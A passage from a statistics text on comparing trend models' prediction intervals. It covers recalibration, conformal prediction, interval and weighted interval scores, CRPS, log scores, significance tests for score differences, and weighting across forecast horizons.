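3. Multiply the model's intervals at that horizon by the factor, and compare the resulting widths with those of the other models.

The formulas of Clements and Hendry show what this does when a forecaster fits both basic trends to 30 years of data that really drift. With enough test forecasts, the factors for the fixed trend would settle near these values:

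| Years ahead | Fixed trend, as calculated | Factor | Fixed trend, stretched | Drifting trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 21.8 | 19.0 |

Before recalibration, the fixed trend's ten-year interval is less than half as wide as the drifting trend's, but afterwards it is about 20% wider. A single factor for all horizons would not work. Using 2.1 throughout would make the one-year interval 10.7 wide instead of the required 7.5, and the twenty-year interval 12.6 wide instead of the required 21.8.

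Large differences in width often shrink once coverage is equal. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) reports the coverage and relative width of several methods' 90% intervals for S&P 500 returns. The table shows four of these methods at a horizon of 130 days. The last column gives a rough recalibration that assumes normal errors.

| Method | Coverage | Relative width | Relative width at 90% coverage |
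|---|---|---|---|
| Central-limit formula | 78.2% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Kernel bootstrap | 81.6% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Naive | 84.9% | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Bayesian | 93.3% | 1.19 | 1.07 |

As published, the widest intervals were 70% wider than the narrowest, but after recalibration the gap is about 19%. Sometimes the gap disappears entirely. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) compares methods for putting an interval around a matching system's error rate. In two of its simulated settings, every method's intervals had the same width at the same coverage, so the methods with narrow intervals had been covering less.

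Stretching an interval around its centre doesn't correct a forecast that is too high or too low. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) describes an alternative that uses the signed errors to set the upper and lower limits separately. It needs more test forecasts, because each limit depends on the errors in one tail.

### One factor can fix one level and spoil another

Clark (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, forecast life expectancy at birth for countries in the Human Mortality Database. The test forecasts had six origins between 1960 and 2010 and looked up to 15 years ahead, giving 1,934 test points. Clark divided each error by the standard deviation the model had forecast. These scaled errors should have had a standard deviation of about 1, but it was 1.57. The intervals were therefore too narrow for their stated level, so Clark multiplied all their widths by 1.57.

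| Stated level | Reach before stretching | Coverage before | Reach after stretching | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±1.28 | 75.7% | ±2.01 | 87.3% |
| 95% | ±1.96 | 86.9% | ±3.08 | 93.7% |

(Reach is in forecast standard deviations.)

The factor nearly corrected the 95% intervals but made the 80% intervals too wide. The stretched 80% interval was about as wide as the original 95% interval, so it contained about the same share of outcomes.

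A single factor works at every level only if the errors have the shape the model assumes. Clark's model assumed a normal distribution, but the errors had heavier tails, and a few very large ones pushed the factor up. Interpolating in the table suggests the 80% intervals needed a factor of only about 1.2, while the 95% intervals needed more than 1.57. In a comparison with a rival model, the stretched 80% intervals would be roughly 30% wider than necessary.

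The alternative is a separate factor for each level, as in *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025), which tunes the intervals for each level on a set of validation years. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for Bayesian intervals that are too narrow because of computing shortcuts. In one experiment, they made normal intervals three times too narrow. The separate factors for the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% levels were between 2.98 and 3.17, and the single factor was 3.08, so either approach worked. They note that a single factor is more stable to estimate, especially for levels close to 100%. An analyst with few test forecasts may therefore have to accept a single factor, but should then check the coverage at more than one level.

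Clark measured the 93.7% coverage on the same test points used to set the factor, so it doesn't show how well the stretched intervals would cover new outcomes. Setting the factor on some test years and measuring coverage on the rest, as with any other modelling choice, would avoid this reuse. The test points also exclude years of war and pandemic, when the misses would probably have been largest.

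### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a systematic form of recalibration that comes with a guarantee. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits a model to one part of the data, forecasts the rest and sorts the absolute errors. For a 90% interval with n errors, the forecaster takes the error with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, then adds it to and subtracts it from the next forecast.

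With 19 errors, the rule picks the 18th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to take any place among the 20, the chance that it is no larger than the 18th is 18 in 20, or 90%. This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or even a correct model. In general, with n errors, the coverage lies between the stated level and 1/(n + 1) above it, according to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025).

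The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from yearly trend forecasts break this condition because they grow with the horizon, errors from overlapping forecasts come in runs, and the pattern behind them can change.

This version also ignores the model's own stated widths and sets the width of its intervals from the size of the model's past errors. Comparing two models' conformal intervals therefore amounts to comparing the accuracy of their central forecasts. A forecaster who wants to keep a model's distinction between calm and turbulent years can apply the same ranking rule to the ratios in the recalibration steps above.

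Errors grow with the horizon, but this is the easiest problem to fix. Multi-step split conformal prediction keeps a separate list of errors for each horizon. If a drifting trend's one-year errors are reused at every horizon, a 90% interval contains the outcome ten years ahead only about 40% of the time. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, tested such an interval, placed around the last observed value, on 2,217 series. One step ahead, its stated 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes, at least as many as any rival's. On six other datasets, with forecasts up to 24 or 30 steps ahead, simple intervals like this contained 84% to 85% of outcomes.

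Separate lists leave few errors for long forecasts, because a ten-year forecast gives no error until ten years have passed. The 40-year record discussed earlier gives 16 errors at ten years and 6 at twenty. The rule for a 90% interval uses the largest of the 16 errors, but at twenty years it needs a seventh error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. The rule needs at least 9 errors for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% one. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (2025) has the same shortage in its tests, with 20 test years for forecasts one year ahead and only one for forecasts twenty years ahead.

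A finite interval can still have coverage far from its target, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of errors the forecaster might have drawn. With 20 independent errors, the true coverage of 90% intervals will usually be somewhere between 78% and 98%. Overlapping ten-year forecasts contain much less information than 20 independent errors.

Recent methods try to handle the dependence between errors. Wang and Girolimetto's software offers five, including one that models the correlation between the errors of overlapping forecasts. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) builds a region for the whole future path. It divides the errors at each horizon by their typical recent size, so that the later years don't dominate, and gives more weight to past situations similar to the present one. Its theory assumes a stationary series, one whose behaviour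 stays the same over time. A record with a trend isn't stationary, though its yearly changes may be.

### Compare widths only among models with acceptable coverage

To choose the sharpest calibrated forecast, many evaluations set a minimum coverage and compare widths only among the methods that reach it. Sabashvili set the minimum at 90% for eight methods tested on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Three methods fell short. Among the other five, multi-step split conformal prediction had the best balance of width and misses, followed by the ordinary formula for ARIMA intervals.

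If the only requirement is a minimum coverage, a model whose 90% intervals contain 99% of outcomes passes but loses on width, although its intervals might be the narrowest after shrinking. It is better to recalibrate the models first and then require coverage on later test forecasts to fall within a band, such as 85% to 95%. The band has to be wider when there are few test forecasts, because with only 20, a band of 85% to 95% would often reject a good model.

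The band should also apply to each horizon and kind of series, not just to the average. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a forecasting model from Google, on simulated series of different types and lengths. The model's 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes on average at every series length, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%.

Some models will reach the coverage target by luck, and picking the narrowest favours those whose intervals are slightly too narrow. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared this rule with one that requires coverage to exceed the target by a safety margin. They wanted the chosen intervals to reach 95% coverage on new data in at least 90% of repeated trials. The first rule missed that goal on all eight datasets, while one form of the margin met it on all eight.

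Yearly records are usually too short for such a margin. With 20 test forecasts and a 90% target, a model with 19 hits would not pass, even if it were the only candidate. An analyst would have to require 20 hits out of 20, which favours intervals that are too wide.

*TabReliBench* (2026) notes that a method that produces even one infinite interval has an infinite average width, and reports how often each method does so. Together, the median width and the share of infinite intervals are more informative than the average width.

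### When future errors don't resemble past ones

Recalibration assumes that a model's future errors will be about as large as its past errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports simulations in which an abrupt change in the process lowered the coverage of split conformal intervals from about 90% to 84%. Several methods that respond to recent errors kept coverage close to 90%.

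One such method, adaptive conformal prediction, changes the stated level after every outcome. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss raises the level for the next interval to 94.5% and a hit lowers it to 89.5%. Intervals therefore widen quickly after misses and narrow slowly after hits. Because the method adjusts only after an outcome, it can't anticipate a sudden change. When *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) added a jump to simulated series, coverage dropped temporarily under all six adaptive methods tested.

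For yearly forecasts, "a while" could be decades. If growth changes this year, a ten-year forecast made today won't count as a miss for ten years. Wang and Girolimetto report that the simplest adaptive method has no established long-run guarantee beyond one step ahead. Other methods have one at each horizon, but it applies to the average over a very long series, not to the forecast from any particular origin.

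No factor estimated from the record of visitors to Australia up to 2015 could have widened either model's interval enough to contain the 2021 outcome, when the border was closed. The drifting trend's interval would have had to be about eight times as wide, and the fixed trend's about fifteen times. The drifting trend's interval would then have reached above 15 million visitors, making it too wide to be useful for planning an ordinary year.

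## Score width and misses together

Recalibration needs enough test forecasts to estimate a factor at every horizon, and a yearly record often has too few. An analyst may then have to choose between one model with narrower intervals and another with fewer misses. Coverage is a poor guide here, because it counts a miss by 100 people the same as a miss by 100,000. The interval score adds a penalty for the size of each miss to the width of the interval.

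### The interval score

For an interval with a stated level of 1 − α,

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Lower scores are better. If the outcome falls inside the interval, the distance is zero and the score is the width. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so every unit of distance adds 20 to the score. The multiplier is 10 for an 80% interval and 40 for a 95% one. Gneiting and Raftery (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005) trace the idea to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and some authors call it the Winkler score.

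Suppose an analyst tests two models' 90% intervals ten times at each of two horizons:

| Horizon | Model | Width | Misses in ten tests | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Narrow | 4 | By 1, 2 and 3 | 20 × 6 ÷ 10 = 12 | 16 |
| Five years | Wide | 10 | By 0.5 | 20 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 1 | 11 |
| One year | Narrow | 3 | By 0.2 | 20 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.4 | 3.4 |
| One year | Wide | 4 | None | 0 | 4 |

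The narrow model scores better one year ahead, and the wide model scores better five years ahead. Averaged over both horizons, the scores are 9.7 for the narrow model and 7.5 for the wide one, which hides the narrow model's advantage at one year. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) suggests also averaging the scores for each horizon separately, because scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate the overall average.

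The size of the misses matters as much as their number. If each of the narrow model's three misses at five years had been 0.1, its coverage would still be 70%, but its score would be 4.6 instead of 16, below the wide model's 11.

### Why shading the interval doesn't pay

With the multiplier set to 2/α, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the interval limits she believes. For example, if she believes that a city's population in 2035 has a 5% chance of exceeding 545,000, she does best to report 545,000 as the upper limit of her 90% interval.

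If she raises the upper limit by 1,000, the interval becomes 1,000 wider, but the penalty falls by up to 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 if the population ends up above the old limit. She gives that a 5% chance, so the expected penalty falls by slightly less than 1,000. If she reduces the upper limit by 1,000, the interval becomes 1,000 narrower, but the expected penalty rises by slightly more than 1,000. Either change makes her expected score worse. By the same reasoning, the best lower limit is the value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high.

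Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting something other than what they believe. On average, such a score doesn't reward overstating or understating uncertainty (Lindgren, 2026, *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*).

For an outcome with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the correct 90% interval is 3.29 wide and has an expected score of 4.13. Halving the width raises the expected score to 6.27, and doubling it raises the score to 6.58. An interval 10% too wide or too narrow scores less than 2% worse. You can therefore use the score to detect badly wrong intervals, but not to detect a slight error in width from a short record.

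Some plausible-looking scores aren't proper. One, where lower is better, adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its centre. Forecasters always get the best expected score by reporting no uncertainty. If the true variance is 4 and the centre is right, a forecaster who reports a variance of 4 has an expected score of 8, while one who reports a variance of 0 has an expected score of 4.

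A proper score can also help identify intervals that are narrow on average only because they are too narrow when uncertainty is greatest. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value is much harder to predict at some times than at others, and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. All three contained between 94.9% and 95.1% of outcomes. The narrowest kind, designed to minimise average width at that coverage, had an average width of 3.79 and a score of 10.64, and it shrank to a single point whenever the uncertainty was largest. Intervals based on the true distribution at each moment were wider, at 4.00 on average, but scored better, at 9.55. A constant interval was 5.45 wide and scored 16.09.

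The same happens with the earlier example of calm and turbulent years. The forecaster who understated the difference between them had narrower intervals on average than the ideal forecaster, but a worse expected interval score (5.73 against 5.16).

### Why a fixed charge per miss fails

A simpler score that adds the same penalty to the width for every miss, large or small, can favour a forecaster who gives no range at all. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, and the penalty is 20. The correct 90% interval is 329 wide and misses one time in ten, so its expected score is 329 + 2 = 331. An interval of zero width at the centre always misses, so it scores 20. Lower scores are better, so the analyst would choose the zero-width interval.

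This is the Casella paradox, named after the statistician George Casella. The correct interval would score better than the empty one if the penalty for a miss were above about 366. If the standard deviation were 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed about 3,660, so no single penalty works for every degree of uncertainty.

This matters for trend models because uncertainty usually grows with the horizon. Askanazi and colleagues show that, with a charge for each miss, the cheapest interval ends where the forecast's probability density equals one divided by the charge. For a drifting trend with known growth, yearly shocks of 2 and a charge of 20, this gives:

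| Years ahead | Standard deviation of the outcome | Coverage of the cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 4 | 76% |
| 9 | 6 | 55% |
| 16 | 8 | 0% (zero width) |

A fixed penalty for each miss that is about right for next year's forecast favours models that are overconfident about the distant future. The interval score avoids this because its penalty is in the same units as the width. If all the numbers are ten times larger, so are the width and the penalty, and the best interval still has 90% coverage.

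Casella and colleagues proposed a different fix in 1993, which replaces the width with width ÷ (width + k), a quantity that never exceeds 1. With a suitable k, the empty interval no longer gets the best score. But the coverage of the best-scoring interval then depends on k and on the true distribution of outcomes, which the analyst doesn't know.

### Which 90% interval?

The argument for honesty assumes that the forecaster leaves 5% of the probability on each side of the interval. Askanazi and colleagues object that an analyst who receives two sets of "90% intervals" often doesn't know whether they were built this way. One forecaster may report equal-tailed intervals and the other the shortest intervals that hold 90% of the probability, and both would be valid 90% intervals.

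For a symmetric forecast with a single peak, the shortest interval and the equal-tailed interval are the same, so the objection has no effect. For a skewed forecast they differ. Askanazi and colleagues construct an example with 75% intervals, in which outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and small values are the most common. The shortest correct interval is 0.13 wide and contains 75% of outcomes. A rival forecaster reports an equal-tailed interval with both limits too high, which is 0.19 wide and contains only 70%. Although the rival's interval is longer and miscalibrated, it has the better expected score, 0.26 against 0.29.

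The shortest interval scores worse because it starts at zero, where outcomes are most common, so all its misses fall above the upper limit, some of them far above. The interval score measures how close the limits are to particular percentiles, and this forecaster chose limits at different ones.

Trend models for quantities that grow by percentages have the same problem. The equal-tailed and shortest 90% intervals from the earlier skewed forecast with a median of 100 are both correct, but their expected interval scores are about 250 and 268. An analyst who didn't know the intervals were of different types would conclude that one model was 7% worse than the other.

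One reply is to specify the percentiles in advance. If every forecaster has to report the 5th and 95th percentiles, the interval score is proper and the objection disappears. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* supports this choice with three results:

- **Equal-tailed intervals** have many suitable scores. If the score must also treat misses above and below alike, and must not change when all values move up or down by the same amount, the interval score is the only one left, apart from rescaled versions of it.
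- **Shortest intervals** have no suitable score for broad classes of distributions that matter in practice.
- **Modal intervals**, which have a fixed length and the highest possible probability of containing the outcome, have essentially one suitable score, which is whether the outcome fell inside.

A small example explains the negative result for shortest intervals. Suppose distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest evenly between 2 and 5. Distribution B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2 and the rest evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. In any blend of the two, even one with 99.9% of A, the range from 0 to 1 holds less than 90%, so the shortest interval is 0 to 2.

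A suitable score would have to favour 0 to 1 by a definite margin under A, but favour 0 to 2 as soon as the blend contained any of B. The expected score under a blend is a weighted average of the expected scores under A and B, so it changes gradually and can't jump. It is still unknown whether a suitable score exists for smoother classes, such as blends of normal distributions.

A simple hit count is the right measure for modal intervals, which have a fixed width. For example, if a water company can only handle demand within 5 million litres of its plan, it needs the 10-million-litre range most likely to contain demand, and the share of hits ranks the candidate ranges correctly.

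Equal-tailed intervals also stay equal-tailed when the scale changes. Exponentiating the 5th and 95th percentiles of the logarithm of GDP gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of GDP. The shortest interval for the logarithm generally doesn't convert into the shortest interval for GDP. An analyst comparing trend models should therefore use percentiles, particularly for Bayesian models, where shortest intervals are common.

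### Scoring the whole distribution

Askanazi and colleagues go further and conclude that forecasters should stop comparing intervals and compare whole forecast distributions, for which proper scores are readily available. This also avoids a weakness of the interval score, which at the 90% level depends on only two percentiles of the forecast.

The weighted interval score combines intervals at several levels with the forecast's median. It multiplies each interval score by α/2 and the absolute error of the median by 1/2, adds the results, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus 1/2.

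Suppose a forecast has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 93 to 107 and a 90% interval from 84 to 116, and the outcome is 120. The weight α/2 cancels the multiplier 2/α, so each interval contributes α/2 times its width plus the distance of the miss:

- The median contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10.
- The 50% interval contributes 0.25 × 14 + 13 = 16.5.
- The 90% interval contributes 0.05 × 32 + 4 = 5.6.

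Dividing the total of 32.1 by 2.5 gives 12.8. Of this, 2.0 comes from the widths and 10.8 from the outcome being higher than forecast. Bracher and colleagues recommend reporting this split, with separate penalties for forecasts that were too high and too low, because it shows why one model scored better than another. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asks teams for 11 intervals and a median so that it can compute the score without the full distribution.

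The weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the number of evenly spaced levels grows. For every possible threshold, a forecast gives a probability that the outcome will be at or below it. The CRPS takes the difference between that probability and what happened (1 if the outcome was at or below the threshold, 0 if it wasn't), squares it, and adds up the squares over all thresholds. For the normal distribution that matches the forecast above, the CRPS is 14.5, so two intervals give only a rough approximation. The CRPS doesn't require an analyst to choose levels. For a forecast that gives a single figure, it equals the absolute error, so an analyst can use it to compare a model that gives intervals with one that doesn't.

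The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes outcomes to which the forecast gave very little probability much more heavily than the CRPS does. With a normal forecast, doubling a large error roughly doubles the CRPS but roughly quadruples the log score. If the forecast gave the outcome zero density, the log score is infinite.

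Bracher and colleagues show how the choice of score can change a ranking. Forecast F expects 60 cases with a standard deviation of 31, forecast G expects 80 with a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The log score is slightly better for F (9.37 against 9.69), whose wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives weighted interval scores of 105.3 for F and 88.9 for G, so G is better on this score, because its percentiles lie closer to 190. If each case needed a hospital bed, a planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G. Neither is enough, but G would have been more useful.

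Proper scores agree on the best forecast if one of the candidates is exactly right. Otherwise they can disagree however much data there is, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and three models centre their normal forecasts correctly but state different spreads:

| Stated standard deviation | 90% interval score | CRPS | Log score |
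|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.27 | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 4.13 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 1.74 |

All three scores rank the correct model first. The interval score and the CRPS rank the overconfident model second, while the log score ranks it last. Candidate trend models are usually all somewhat wrong, so an analyst has to decide which errors matter most. The log score is suitable when a single badly misjudged year would be a disaster, and the CRPS when losses grow roughly in proportion to the error.

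### Natural scale or logarithms

The scale of the data affects these scores as well as the interval widths. For example, the earlier quantity grows 5% a year and goes from 100 to 165 in ten years. One model's 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 2% to 4%, and another's runs from 5.9% to 7.9%. The first misses the actual rate by 1 percentage point and the second by 0.9.

| Model's interval for growth | Interval for the level | Score on the natural scale | Score in logarithms |
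|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 122 to 149 | 341 | 2.2 |
| 5.9% to 7.9% | 180 to 220 | 350 | 2.0 |

The second model scores better in logarithms because its growth forecast was closer. The first scores better on the natural scale, where overestimating growth is penalized more than underestimating it. The interval score is proper on both scales, so each ranking is valid for its own scale. Bosse and colleagues note that the log score ranks the models the same way on both scales, because converting the data changes every model's score by the same amount.

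Scale matters even more when an analyst averages scores over many series. On the natural scale, a forecast for a country of 50 million people can have a score thousands of times larger than one for a town, so the average mostly reflects the largest places. Bracher and colleagues argue that this is useful because it directs attention to where the numbers are large. Bosse and colleagues reply that it gives little weight to other useful information, such as whether a model can predict a rise while numbers are still low. Bracher and colleagues' argument is stronger for a national planner, while Bosse and colleagues' is stronger for someone choosing a model to use in many towns.

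### Splitting the score

An interval score is a single number, and two models can have similar scores for different reasons. Allen and colleagues (2025) split the average score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a fixed interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all the outcomes, so it is the same for every model. Discrimination is how much a model's forecasts could improve on that score after perfect recalibration, so it measures how much information they contain. Miscalibration is how much that recalibration would lower the model's score.

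The split gives a clear account of three of the imaginary forecasters from the earlier simulation. The values follow from the normal distribution:

| Forecaster | Interval score | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.13 | 5.83 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Climatological | 5.83 | 5.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-spread | 6.27 | 5.83 | 1.71 | 2.14 |

The half-spread forecaster knows μ, but its intervals are too narrow, which hurts its score more than knowing μ helps. It therefore scores worse than the climatological forecaster, which ignores μ. Widening the half-spread intervals would fix them, but changing the width of the climatological intervals would not make them more informative.

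In practice, nobody knows the perfectly recalibrated intervals, so Allen and colleagues estimate them from the data, assuming only that higher intervals tend to go with higher outcomes. They applied this to eight methods for predicting how many comments a Facebook post would receive, with 8,190 posts as tests. Four of the methods were:

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Interval score |
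|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with conformal adjustment | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Neural network without adjustment | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |
| Random forest with locally varying widths | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |
| Ridge regression | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 |

A rule that picks the narrowest intervals among methods with good coverage would select the first method, but the second has a much better score. The random forest's intervals are only slightly wider than the second method's and have perfect average coverage, yet its score is 74% higher. Its discrimination and miscalibration are both high, so its intervals contain useful information but are wrong for many individual posts. Average coverage and width hide this, as they did for calm and turbulent years.

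The method needs about 500 forecasts to give reasonable estimates, far more than a single yearly record contains. On a dataset of 433 pupils' test results, most of the eight methods had more miscalibration than discrimination, so they did worse than the fixed interval. An analyst can also compare methods with a fixed interval on a short record, as long as the interval is set from earlier data. For a quantity with a trend, the fixed interval should describe yearly changes rather than levels.

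A short record is also enough for the simpler split of the score into width, misses above and misses below. In the worked example, the narrow model's score of 16 at five years consists of 4 for width and 12 for misses. If all three missed outcomes were above the upper limit, raising both limits by 1 would reduce the misses to 0, 1 and 2 and the score to 10, provided no other outcome then fell below the lower limit. The narrow model would then beat the wide one without getting wider. As with recalibration, the analyst would have to confirm the improvement on later outcomes.

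### Is the difference more than luck?

The wide model's 5-point advantage at five years comes from ten tests and depends heavily on one of them. If the narrow model's worst miss had been 0.4 instead of 3, its score would have been 10.8, below the wide model's 11.

Both models should be scored on the same test forecasts, because Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix forecast quality with task difficulty. The analyst can then subtract one model's score from the other's for each test. In 2021, both visitor models missed by about 6.75 million, so each had a penalty of about 20 × 6.75 = 135 million. That penalty would dominate either model's average, but most of it cancels in the difference.

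Suppose that in the worked example the wide model's only miss came in the same test as the narrow model's worst one. The ten differences at five years (narrow minus wide) are then −6 seven times, and 14, 34 and 44. Their average is 5. Lindgren gives the usual estimate of its uncertainty:

standard error = √[sum of (difference − average difference)² ÷ (n(n − 1))]

The standard error here is √(3,290 ÷ 90) = 6.0, which is larger than the advantage of 5. At one year the average difference is −0.6 with a standard error of 0.4, which is also weak evidence. With tests as variable as the five-year ones, it would take about 60 independent tests for an advantage of 5 to reach twice its standard error.

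The standard error is a rough guide when a few large differences dominate. A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. If the two models were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign. Ten tests allow 1,024 combinations of signs, and 470 of them (46%) give an average difference of at least 5 in either direction, so luck could easily explain the wide model's lead.

Both calculations treat the ten tests as independent, which is reasonable one year ahead but not five. Five-year forecasts from neighbouring origins share four of their five years of shocks, so their score differences tend to move together. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Bracher and colleagues describe as the most common test for score differences, allows for this:

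test statistic = average difference ÷ √[(g₀ + 2g₁ + 2g₂ + … + 2gₕ₋₁) ÷ n]

Here h is the horizon, g₀ is the variance of the differences, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the covariances between differences one, two and more origins apart. With enough tests, a value beyond ±1.96 would arise by luck only about 5% of the time. For one-year forecasts the formula contains only g₀, and the test is almost the same as the simple calculation above.

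Ten forecast origins are too few for this significance test at a five-year horizon. If the narrow model's three misses came at the fifth, sixth and seventh origins, the covariances in the formula add up to a variance of −11 before dividing by n. A variance can't be negative, so the test can't be calculated. A rough alternative is to assume a pattern for the correlation that overlapping forecasts create between differences. If that correlation falls evenly from 0.8 for neighbouring origins to zero for origins five years apart, the standard error roughly doubles, from 6 to 12. The wide model's lead of 5 is then almost no evidence of which model will be better in future.

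Testing many series helps, but their scores aren't independent either. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of several series, and that forecasts made at the same time for several horizons raise a similar difficulty. A cautious approach is to average the score differences over all the series at each forecast origin, in logarithms if the series differ greatly in size, and run the test on those averages. A recession that hits 17 countries in the same year then counts as one event instead of 17. For several horizons, the analyst can test each one separately or give the whole path of forecasts a single score.

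## Judge near and far horizons separately

Giving a trend model a single score for all horizons weights each horizon, often without the analyst noticing. Interval scores grow with the horizon, while the number of test forecasts shrinks.

In the earlier 40-year record with the first origin after 15 years, forecasts at every horizon from one to twenty years give 310 tests. For a correct drifting trend with a known growth rate, the tests and scores divide up like this:

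| Years ahead | Share of the tests | Share of the total score, all tests pooled | Share of the total score, each horizon averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 37% | 23% | 14% |
| 6–10 | 29% | 30% | 23% |
| 11–15 | 21% | 28% | 29% |
| 16–20 | 13% | 20% | 34% |

Pooled coverage mostly reflects performance in the near years. Here, a model would have pooled coverage of 90% if its 90% intervals contained 95% of outcomes up to ten years ahead but only 80% beyond that. An average of the scores at each horizon mostly reflects performance in the far years.

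The best model can also change with the horizon. Suppose a record scatters around a line of known position, each year's deviation carries over 90% into the next year, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 1. One analyst fits a drifting trend. Another fits a fixed trend that treats each year's scatter as independent. Neither model is right, and their expected 90% interval scores cross:

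| Years ahead | Drifting trend | Fixed trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| Average | 9.9 | 9.5 |

The average favours the fixed trend, although its score for next year is more than twice as bad.

### Report, scale or weight

The safest course is to report coverage, width and score for each horizon, along with the number of tests behind them. With twenty horizons, grouping them into three or four bands makes the results easier to read. Readers can then look only at the horizons they care about.

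Sometimes an analyst still needs one ranking across all horizons. Dividing each model's average score by a simple benchmark's score at the same horizon stops the far years from dominating, but the ranking can depend on how the ratios are averaged. With the fixed trend as the benchmark, the drifting trend's ratios in the table are 0.45, 0.92, 1.21 and 1.62. Their arithmetic mean is 1.05, so the drifting trend looks 5% worse. With the drifting trend as the benchmark, the fixed trend's ratios average 1.19, so the fixed trend looks 19% worse. The geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product of the four ratios) removes the contradiction. It is 0.95 with the fixed trend as the benchmark and 1.06 with the drifting trend as the benchmark, so the drifting trend looks slightly better either way.

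Scaling still gives a 10% improvement the same weight next year as in year twenty. If a decision depends on particular years, the weights should reflect how much each year matters to it. A town that uses the one-year forecast to hire teachers and the ten-year forecast to build classrooms might put 70% of the weight on year one and 30% on year ten. The drifting trend then scores 6.4 and the fixed trend 9.5. A water company planning a reservoir might put 20% on year ten and 80% on year twenty. The drifting trend then scores 14.6 and the fixed trend 9.5. When scores cross like this, the choice of weights can favour either model, so the analyst should fix the weights before seeing the scores.

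A forecaster could also use a different model for each horizon. In this example the drifting trend scores better up to year six and the fixed trend scores better from year seven. But the published 90% interval would then narrow from 8.3 in year six to 7.5 in year seven, even though year seven is harder to forecast, and the central forecast would probably jump too. Switching is fine for separate decisions about separate years, but a plan that depends on the whole path, such as a pension fund's contributions, needs one model throughout.

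### Economic series at 10, 25 and 50 years

Few records are long enough to compare horizons decades apart. Lunsford and West used 136 yearly series of about 150 years each to forecast average values over the next 10, 25 and 50 years with six models, and they never averaged across horizons. They checked 68% intervals because judging 90% intervals would take more data on extreme outcomes than even these records contain. (The 2026 version appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics*, but the figures here come from the 2024 working paper.)

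Three of the models are simple:

- **Independent years:** each year's value scatters around a constant average.
- **Autoregressive:** part of each year's deviation from the average carries over into the next year.
- **Random walk:** each year starts from the previous year's value, and shocks never fade.

For quantities that grow, such as GDP or population, Lunsford and West modelled yearly growth instead of the level. Applied to growth, the independent-years model makes the level a drifting trend with constant average growth, and the random walk makes it a drifting trend whose growth rate also drifts.

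The economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson designed the other three models for long-range uncertainty. A 25-year average depends on slow swings in the record, and yearly ups and downs provide little information about those. The method therefore compares the record with a few cosine waves. The first wave falls from a peak at the start of the record to a trough at the end, the second falls and returns to its peak, and each later one moves faster. In a 48-year record with eight waves, the slowest takes 96 years to complete a cycle and the fastest takes 12. Multiplying the record by a wave and averaging the products gives one number, which measures how strongly the record moves at that speed. The models forecast from these eight numbers and the record's average, and discard faster movements.

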